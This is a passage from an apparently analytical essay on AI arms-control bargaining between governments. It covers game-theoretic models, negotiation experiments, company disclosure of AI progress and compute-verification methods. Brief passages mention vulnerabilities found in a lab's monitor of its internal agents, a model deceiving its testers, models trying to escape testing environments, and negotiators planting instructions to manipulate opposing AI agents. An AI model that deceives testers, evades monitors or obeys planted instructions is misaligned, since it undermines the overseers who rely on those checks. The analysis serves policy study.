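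This result probably doesn't help much with AI. Yildiz notes that people may still wait if they expect to do well without any agreement, or if each expects the other to change its mind. Both seem likely here. A government that expects to win the race may prefer winning to any deal, and new models arrive so often that each side can expect the next one to prove it right. The optimism in Yildiz's model is also about who will have more bargaining power, whereas governments may disagree about whether they need an agreement at all.

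### Experiments on an uncertain danger line

Even if everyone holds the same beliefs, some kinds of uncertainty do more damage than others. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played a game for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group bought too few chips, every player lost a much larger sum. Players first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

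In the basic game, the group needed 150 chips, and each player lost €15 if it fell short. Other versions made the loss uncertain (€10 to €20), the number of chips uncertain (100 to 200), or both. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), a follow-up with narrower ranges, reports on 500 students. Its results at the two extremes match the first experiment's exactly, so it seems to reuse those groups. The table combines the two papers.

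| Chips needed | Loss per player | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the damage did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold was disastrous. When the range of possible thresholds was widest, groups bought an average of only 77 chips, although their members had together pledged about 158 and had proposed higher targets than the groups who knew the threshold.

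The players' incentives explain most of this. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 150, a player who holds back one chip loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has 200, holding back one chip saves the player €1 and raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That costs the player €0.15 on average, plus the €0.05 the chip would have paid, although the ten players together lose €2. When the range is 145–155, one chip changes the chance by ten points, which is worth €1.50 to the player, so contributing it still makes sense. When the range is 140–160, the change is worth only €0.75, and the player does better by keeping the chip. In theory, the dividing line is a range of 15.8 chips, and the players' behavior changed sharply between ranges of 10 and 20.

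Players contribute more when they know that a threshold exists, even if they don't know exactly where, than when there is none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a later study that reviews these experiments. Barrett and Dannenberg think that when the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, countries need to create their own penalties, such as trade restrictions on those that stay out of an agreement.

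These results are discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. If they carry over, negotiators would gain more from narrowing down which capabilities would cause a disaster than from settling how bad it would be. But the players were anonymous students who met for one real game, while the two governments can watch each other for years and retaliate.

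The size of the loss also matters, even though uncertainty about it did not. The dividing line moves in proportion to the loss, so if each player could have lost €150 instead of €15, even the 100–200 range would in theory have been narrow enough for cooperation to hold. A government that thinks an AI disaster could threaten human survival should therefore be willing to keep to a limit even if the danger line is very uncertain, provided it expects the other side to do the same. A government that expects an expensive but survivable accident has much more reason to cheat.

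## Bargaining when each side knows something the other does not

Nobody knows how dangerous advanced AI will become, but a government or company knows a lot about its own models, plans and accidents that the other side would like to know. This *private information*, as economists call it, can prevent a deal that would have left both sides better off, even when both negotiators are sensible and want to agree.

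### Why each side bluffs

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war is so destructive that some settlement should nearly always leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that each side knows more than its opponent about its own strength and willingness to suffer, and has a reason to mislead the other about both. A side that seems strong, or seems not to need a deal, gets better terms.

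Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement to limit frontier models is worth 16 in total to two parties, A and B. A gets 0 without it. The least B will accept, its reservation value, is 12 if it has a strong unreleased model and 4 if it doesn't, and A thinks the two are equally likely. A makes one final offer. If A offers 12, B always accepts and A keeps 4. If A offers 4, B accepts half the time and A then keeps 12, for an average of 6, so A offers 4. If B has the model, the talks fail, even though an agreement could have given B 12 and left another 4 to share.

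B could say that it has the model. But it would say so even if it didn't, because being believed is worth 8 to it, so A has no reason to believe the claim. Demonstrating the model would be convincing, but might also help A build one. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Japan's commanders thought their chances were about even, while Russian leaders expected to win. Japan could have corrected the Russians only by revealing military information that would have helped them prepare.

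Governments sometimes withhold secrets from their own negotiators. In April 1961 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, sincerely denied that the United States was behind air raids on Cuba, because nobody had told him that the CIA had organized them. His denial was convincing for a short time and then damaged his credibility. A finance minister could make the same mistake about AI if no company has briefed the minister on its best model.

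### A limit on every negotiating procedure

A cleverer procedure might seem able to get the truth out of both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can fully succeed under these conditions:

- A seller has one object, and a buyer may want it. Each knows what it is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and one value is no guide to the other.
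- Each value could fall anywhere in a known range, and the ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both care only about their average gain, and either can walk away.
- No outsider puts money in.

No procedure can then guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. This holds whether they haggle, submit sealed bids or hire a mediator.

To remove any temptation for the buyer or the seller to misstate the object's value, the buyer should pay only what it is worth to the seller, and the seller should receive everything it is worth to the buyer. Each then gets the whole gain from the sale, so a third party has to cover the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

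*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) works out the loss from bluffing in one bargaining procedure. The buyer and the seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then in the simplest equilibrium the buyer bids two-thirds of the value plus 1/12, and the seller asks for two-thirds of the cost plus 1/4. Neither can do better by naming a different price while the other follows this rule.

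A buyer who values the object at 0.7 therefore bids 0.55. Bidding slightly more would win some extra deals worth 0.15 each, but it would also raise the price of every deal the buyer would have made anyway. At 0.55 these two effects cancel out.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Buyer's bid | Seller's price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.45 | Sale at 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.58 | No sale, though both could have gained |
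| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | No sale, and none was worthwhile |

Trade happens only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4. The average gain is 9/64 (about 0.141), which is 84 percent of the maximum possible average of 1/6 (about 0.167). The two sides miss 44 percent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the deals with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case.

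### How AI talks differ from a sale

The theorem does not apply to some AI agreements because both sides are sure to gain from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that receiving incident alerts is worth at least 3 to A and providing them costs B at most 1. A payment of 2 from A to B always works, and neither side needs to know the other's exact figure. Private information is an obstacle when it's unclear whether there is anything to gain, which is more typical of a cap on training or a pause.

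Other differences make AI talks harder. In the theorem, learning the seller's secret would not change how much the buyer values the object. But if B learned that A's newest model deceives its testers, that should change B's view of its own models too. Offers also reveal information. If A proposes a pause, B may conclude that A has fallen behind and therefore lose interest.

Negotiators could also get around the theorem by bringing in other subjects or having an outsider pay. It helps, too, if neither side is clearly the buyer. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) showed that partners who own equal shares of something can always arrange for it to go to whoever values it most. Each partner might end up buying or selling, so exaggerating what it is worth could backfire. Two governments that started with equal shares of a computing budget and then traded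 them would be in a similar position.

### What is private in AI

| Private fact | Who usually knows first | What its holder may want others to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of unreleased models | The developer | Strong, to get better terms, or weak, to avoid regulation |
| Pace of internal progress | The developer | The same |
| Incidents | The developer's safety and security staff | That little went wrong |
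| Resolve, or how long a side would hold out | The leader or chief executive | That waiting is easy |

Companies hold most of this information before governments do, and the best evidence comes from Anthropic. Staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

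They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Their main measurement combines many benchmarks into one score, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The same calculation gave only 1.4 times when they included other developers' models.

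Outsiders would have struggled to see this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once but otherwise continued at its old pace. A Chinese analyst could honestly have reached that conclusion while Anthropic's staff knew it was wrong.

The public still can't check the finding. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and the evaluators disclose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

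Anthropic's public wording was also less informative than its private wording. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was not false, but it would have given readers the wrong impression. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace. On 10 November the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

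Legislators, like the public, have not obtained the full report. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for it, but White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British office, refused in a letter of 4 December and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking to see it in confidence by 11 December. That seems a reasonable compromise, since the company's stated worry is about rival developers.

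A company may not even know everything its own AI agents do. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, both nonprofits, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems. A government that promises to report every incident relies on this kind of monitoring to detect incidents in the first place.

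### The weaknesses in cryptography

In other cases a company tells one government and nobody else. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government "promptly" and consulted it on what to reveal. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They are also keeping the exact dates of discovery secret, so outsiders can't judge how long the companies knew before telling the government.

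Three US agencies had already announced on 2 December that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). They saw no immediate and widespread threat. But one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

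Chinese negotiators now know that the US government has learned something important about breaking codes, but they don't know what it is. The companies say the flaws aren't an immediate threat to the public. That is probably true, but Chinese officials can't check it and have good reason to prepare for worse. They might also wonder what else the companies have found. The United States can't easily reassure them, because the obvious way to prove the claim would be to name the flawed algorithms, which would help attackers everywhere.

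### When disclosure helps and when it speeds up a race

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why people sometimes reveal private information voluntarily. If sellers lose nothing by proving the quality of their goods, those with the best goods will do so. Buyers then expect less of the sellers who stay silent, so those with the next-best goods prove theirs too, and so on until buyers assume that anyone still silent has the worst goods. This works poorly for AI because proof can require revealing a valuable method. When Anthropic removes evidence from a report, readers can't tell whether it is hiding bad news or protecting such a method. METR at least kept the right to disclose how far its conclusions depended on what Anthropic removed.

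Revealing how an AI model works lets rivals copy it. Revealing only how capable it is can also be dangerous, because it may change how hard they race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) studied this in *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, with more safety slowing it down. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

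In an example with invented numbers, each of two teams can have a capability anywhere from 0 to 2, safety ranges from 0 to 1, and the loser gets nothing. The model gives the following results.

| What the teams know (illustrative) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Both teams' | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety more than one that knows nothing about its position, which has little reason to think that cutting safety will decide the race. When both positions are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, so a team that is 0.1 ahead accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes a disaster is equally bad for all the teams. A government that expected to survive its rival's accident might choose differently.

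Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, the weaker team sometimes wins, and they found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is decisive. Openness leads teams to cut corners if they discover they are close, but to stop if they discover they are far apart. They found that the benefit usually outweighs the harm unless small leads matter a great deal.

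How people behave when they are behind therefore matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. This is unlikely to reflect temperament alone, because unsafe development was also faster, so habitual risk-takers should have tended to be ahead. Participants often took the unsafe option even when the maximum private risk was 90 percent. However, they were racing for small sums, and a government that falls behind can also ask for an agreement.

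This suggests that governments should start by telling each other about dangers rather than about their positions in the race. They can report, without revealing who is ahead, that a kind of model tries to escape its testing environment. But racing encourages secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues, so such exchanges are easiest to set up before the race gets close.

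### Why a long future makes bargaining harder

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon showed that expecting to deal with each other for a long time can both help and hinder cooperation between states. It makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a state that cheats has more to lose, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because those terms will matter for longer.

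Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one possible agreement gives 6 a year to A and 4 to B, and another gives 4 to A and 6 to B. Without an agreement, both get 0. A can accept the second agreement now, or refuse for a year and hope that B gives in. If A refuses, it gives up 4 that year, and if B then gives in, A gets an extra 2 in every remaining year. Either side could also cheat in the first year, which would gain it 10 once and end the agreement.

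| The agreement matters for (illustrative) | Is holding out worthwhile? | Does the side getting 4 cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | No, since success brings only 4 | Yes, since it loses only 8 |
| 11 years | Yes, if B is more than 20% likely to give in | No, since it would lose 40 |

A side can claim to be in no hurry, but the most convincing way to show that resolve is to wait. If METR's estimate is right, waiting also has a bigger downside than before, because AI now progresses about as much during one year of talks as it used to in two.

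A short agreement with a renewal date would lower the stakes of the first round, and the parties might sign it sooner. It would also weaken the incentive to comply, particularly for a government that thought it could win the race before the renewal date, so it would need inspection more than a long agreement would.

### Why a biased mediator can be believed

If two sides can't trust each other's claims, they may trust a third party. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) showed that choosing a neutral one can be a mistake, although that is the usual advice.

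In an invented example, A and B are dividing 10. B is either firm and will accept no less than 6, or flexible and will accept 3. A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is flexible. Without a mediator, A would offer 3, because that earns it 4.2 on average, while offering 6 would leave it with 4. The talks would then fail 40 percent of the time. A mediator who knows which type B is could prevent this. But a mediator who cares only about getting a deal will always call B firm, because an offer of 6 never fails, so A learns nothing from the mediator and still offers 3.

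Now suppose the mediator is A's friend. If B were flexible, the friend would want A to offer 3 and keep 7. So when the friend warns that B is firm, A believes it and offers 6. The talks never fail, and A averages 5.8.

The end of the Kosovo war fits this fairly well. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, and in June 1999 its envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade with Finland's president, Martti Ahtisaari, to present peace terms. Slobodan Milošević accepted them the next day. However, ten weeks of bombing had also shown that NATO was firm.

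UN Secretary-General António Guterres would struggle to convince Washington that Beijing won't give way on AI, because he so plainly wants an agreement. A close American ally would be more convincing. Similarly, Beijing would have more reason to believe its own scientists than Western ones about what American companies won't accept.

A mediator also needs information of its own. Yang and Nyarko (2026) note in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, citing Fey and Ramsay, that simply adding a mediator doesn't give rational parties a reason to be honest. METR played a similar role between Anthropic and the public because it could examine the evidence itself. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models and could decide whether to invite METR back. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed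 with Anthropic that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe. Because METR exists to look for dangers, its agreement is probably more persuasive than a warning would have been.

### AI systems as go-betweens, advisers and delegates

Both sides might also confide in software. Yang and Nyarko tested this in January 2026 by pairing 344 Americans online to negotiate the sale of a web domain by text chat. In half of the experiment, the pairs kept whatever deal they made. In the other half, the language model GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

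Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. People who had the go-between rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who did not. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals, and the model mostly added details such as when to pay and who would transfer the domain. Only 16 percent of these pairs had included anything beyond the price in their own deals.

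The timing helps because a buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is open but can safely reveal it once the price is settled. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang, in which 94 percent of suppliers recommended the buyer's favorite location after winning the contract, while only 42 percent did so beforehand. Earlier software that reopened finished deals did much worse. In one study it improved only 21 of 163 inefficient agreements, partly because people had to negotiate with each other again.

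Still, the benefit is uncertain. Nobody interviewed the comparison group, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention. The bonus was at most $3, and the participants rated their deals but never had to carry them out.

Handing the negotiation over to AI is a bigger step. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each person privately knew what the chips were worth to them. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore the help on any turn.

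| Kind of help | What the AI did | Would choose it again | Change in the group's share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggested a move | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | Commented on the player's planned move | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | Moved for the player, who couldn't veto it | 19% | +8.4 points |

Groups without AI had achieved about 54 percent of the possible gains. Zhu and colleagues think the advisers achieved so little because players changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to cautious, even swaps. The evidence that delegates helped is weak. The result is no longer statistically significant after correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10), and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. Players also had only 60 seconds a turn and spent more than ten of them waiting for the AI, which left users of the adviser little time to think.

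Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) tested delegates on a much larger scale in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. People wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents generally did better, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants tried to manipulate the opposing agent with planted instructions, which would be a serious danger for an agent that had been given a government's reservation value.

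These results may not carry over to states. The chip traders had exact values for the AI to work with, whereas a government would first have to decide what an AI agreement is worth to it. Ministers would be unlikely to accept a delegate they couldn't overrule, so they would probably use AI as an adviser, a role in which the experiment found almost no benefit. The chip traders also couldn't see who was using AI, so nobody could gain by visibly delegating to a tough negotiator, as a government might.

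Protecting what each side confides is a harder problem. A buyer's deadline no longer needs to be secret once the price is fixed, but information about the strength of an unreleased model would still be useful to a rival months after the signing. Each government would also have to trust whoever built and hosted the go-between. China would be unlikely to confide in an American company's model, or the United States in a Chinese one.

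Governments could start with a less sensitive task by having an AI system help draft the basic details that the US–China incident channel still lacks. Neither side would have to tell the system a secret, and the go-between in the domain experiment was best at noticing what two people had forgotten to settle.

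## Verification and what it requires of the people at the table

Governments that don't believe each other's claims about AI can ask to check them. *Verification*, or checking whether other parties keep an agreement, deters cheating only if cheaters are likely enough to be caught. But inspections that thorough may reveal so many secrets that a government would rather have no agreement. Engineers can sometimes reduce this problem by finding a way to check that reveals less, but skilled bargaining can't solve it.

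### How likely detection has to be

Suppose that a party that secretly breaks an agreement gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *L* if the other side catches it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. The party does at least as well by complying when this is zero or less, which requires

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

In an invented example where *g* is 20 and *L* is 30, the chance of detection has to be at least 40 percent. Inspectors would then be able to miss up to 60 percent of violations and still deter them.

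Suppose also that an agreement is worth 8 to each side, and that the secrecy each side loses to inspection is worth 15 times the detection chance. At a 40 percent chance, each side loses 6, so both still benefit. If a side could gain 60 from a secret project, perhaps by winning the race outright, the chance has to be 67 percent. Each side would then lose 10, which is more than the agreement is worth, so no agreement is possible.

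| Gain from cheating (illustrative) | Loss if caught | Secrecy cost, times detection chance | Detection needed | Cost to each side | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 15 | 40% | 6 | Yes |
| 60 | 30 | 15 | 67% | 10 | No |
| 60 | 60 | 15 | 50% | 7.5 | Yes, barely |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% | 6.7 | Yes |

The last two rows show that a harsher penalty or a less revealing inspection could rescue the agreement. But a penalty works only if somebody imposes it. NIPP (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If the other side acted on only half of the violations it found, and cheats kept their gains from the rest, inspectors in the first row would need to find 80 percent of violations. That would cost 12, too much for the agreement to be worth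 having.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on building guarantees into AI chips, treat the unrestricted race that would follow as the penalty for cheating on an agreement. If cooperation is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only for a government with a better than 74 percent chance of winning once it has cheated. If winning is worth 2, the figure falls to 56 percent. Quick detection helps because it shortens the cheat's head start. But in this calculation, losing the race is worth no more than a catastrophe, so a government that expected to survive losing would find cheating more tempting.

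### When inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to limiting arms. In their model, one state may arm and the other may respond by arming too or by attacking. Inspectors have to see enough to detect arming quickly, but what they see may also help their government attack. If they learn too much, their government gains more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Without this danger, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could add inspectors until neither could cheat unnoticed.

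They find the problem in three different settings. One is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programs. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

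Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have shown France, which was relying on Britain's promise of protection, how poorly supplied British forces were.

The third setting was the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere, at any time, to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. It later decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections, and American experts devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

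This history supports the argument well, but some of Coe and Vaynman's conclusions go too far. They think the Iraq war would have been avoided if inspections had posed no threat to Saddam. But the United States also wanted Saddam out of power, so a clean inspection report might not have prevented the war.

A rival explanation is that states use arms control to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) identifies this as one of three purposes, along with disarmament and stability. A state that expects to win a race may refuse a fair limit even if the inspectors are discreet. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to spend as little as possible to get it. The reply is less convincing for AI because frontier models earn money and do useful work, whereas weapons are mostly an expense. Limiting the models gives up some of that value, so in the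 illustrative case the agreement might be worth much less than 8 even before inspections are considered.

According to New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty.

### Whether AI is too useful to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extend the argument to technologies with both military and civilian uses. They sort 24 of them by how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. They also ask how widely armies and businesses use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see.

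| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognize | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles of this kind | Warships, aircraft: agreements with little or restricted inspection |
| Military version hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states could tolerate | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement would reveal too many other secrets. International inspectors can enter nuclear plants because a plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. An AI system's code might reveal a great deal about both the armed forces and the economy. They suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of what they build, but acknowledge that this allows a response only after the damage is done.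 That is a serious drawback if the damage is losing control of an AI system.

Their pessimism applies better to limits on military AI than to limits on all frontier AI. If nobody may train a model above a certain size, inspectors don't need to find out whether a model is meant for a bank or an army. Coe and Vaynman mention that a ban on making any mechanized vehicles between the wars would similarly have been easier to check, but very costly for civilians. A cap on frontier training would affect a much smaller part of the economy. But it wouldn't solve the secrecy problem, because the data centers inspectors visited would still hold commercial and military secrets.

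### What researchers propose to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that a party's declarations are true and checking that they are complete. A party would declare its data centers, chips and large computing jobs. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one approach, "compute accounting", which is to show that too little computing time is left over for a violation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center can supply 7 million chip-hours a month and inspectors confirm that 6.8 million went to permitted work. If a forbidden training run needs 1 million, the center can't have carried one out alone that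 month. The inspectors could confirm the declared work by rerunning parts of it on a small cluster that both sides trusted not to leak information.

The table also draws on *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which rates methods for finding out where exported chips end up.

| Method | How ready it is | What inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Usable now, but someone must check them | How many chips there are, and where |
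| On-site inspection | Usable now | Potentially a lot about the site |
| Remote video | Fairly well established | Less, once the cameras are in place |
| Locating a chip by how fast it replies to a signal | New for this purpose, though the technology exists | Roughly where the chip is |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Whatever the person knows and will say |
| Limiting data flow between groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing technology | Little, since nobody has to see the code |
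| Rerunning jobs, tapping networks, measuring power use | Needs research | Little, if the equipment is secure |
| Security features inside chips | Needs research, and perhaps new chips | Little, if neither side can tamper with them |

The verification methods that governments could use soonest tend to reveal the most. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so an agreement reached soon could rely on inspectors walking through data centers. But Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that governments are most likely to refuse this kind of inspection.

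Limiting data flow looks like one of the better compromises. Chips in a group of, say, 128 would exchange data quickly with each other but very slowly with anything outside the group. They could still answer users' questions in text, but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Another possibility is to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to compare the chip's activity with what its owner declared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. But in 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that determined states could get around the chip-based methods and attached devices until research had advanced substantially.

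Even the simpler technical methods need secure chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates the signal-delay check as highly effective and not invasive, but Scher and Thiergart warn that chips probably need better tamper protection before anyone can rely on them to report their location.

Other proposals vary how much inspectors see. The draft agreement from Scher and colleagues would adapt verification methods to how sensitive each site is for national security, and make a party switch off chips whose use inspectors couldn't confirm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only whether the code breaks the rules. Both sides would have to trust that system, which is also the problem with using an AI go-between.

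Undeclared computing power is probably the weakest point in all these plans. Koopmanschap and Barten find that large facilities are fairly easy to detect but that small ones are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Detection will therefore get harder if better algorithms make it possible to break the rules with less computing power. Tracking new chips is more promising, since very few companies can make them. The compliance condition depends on how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and on what would happen after a violation, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine either question.

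### How a pause can run out of time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan asks how long a verified pause could last between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion initially provides 81 percent of the follower's progress, but it closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

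Suppose that both countries stop improving their AI systems but keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity grows more slowly and doubles only once a year. A follower that secretly restarts a year into the pause is no closer to the leader than on the first day, but it can catch up in 8.6 months. If it restarts after two years, it needs only 5.7 months. This catch-up time is the *response window*, the time the leader has to discover the cheating and restart.

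The next step in the model is to calculate how much monitoring would deter the follower from cheating. Each country gets 2.5 from the agreement before paying for monitoring, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time. If it is caught in time, it gets 1, the same as in an open race. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it succeeds and loses it 1.5 if it is caught, so the compliance condition requires a detection chance of at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent.

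Inspectors have to achieve this within the response window. If violations come to light at random at a rate of *m* a month, the chance of catching one within *w* months is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. To keep that chance the same as *w* shrinks, *m* must rise in proportion, which raises the cost of monitoring. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, which is how much more the agreement is worth to it than a race.

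| Months into the pause (illustrative) | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 1.50 | Only just |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In the example, cooperation is possible for 18.9 months, about half of the 36-month pause. That figure changes a lot when the assumptions change.

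| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Cheating by the leader also gets faster as computing power grows | 12.4 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, and relies on its own research | Never possible |
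| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so 18.9 months isn't a forecast. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, and that a follower gains a decisive advantage by catching up with the paused leader. In the simulation, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the most advanced AI first. A 32 percent chance of detection only removes the incentive to cheat. A follower that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time, which many governments would find unacceptable.

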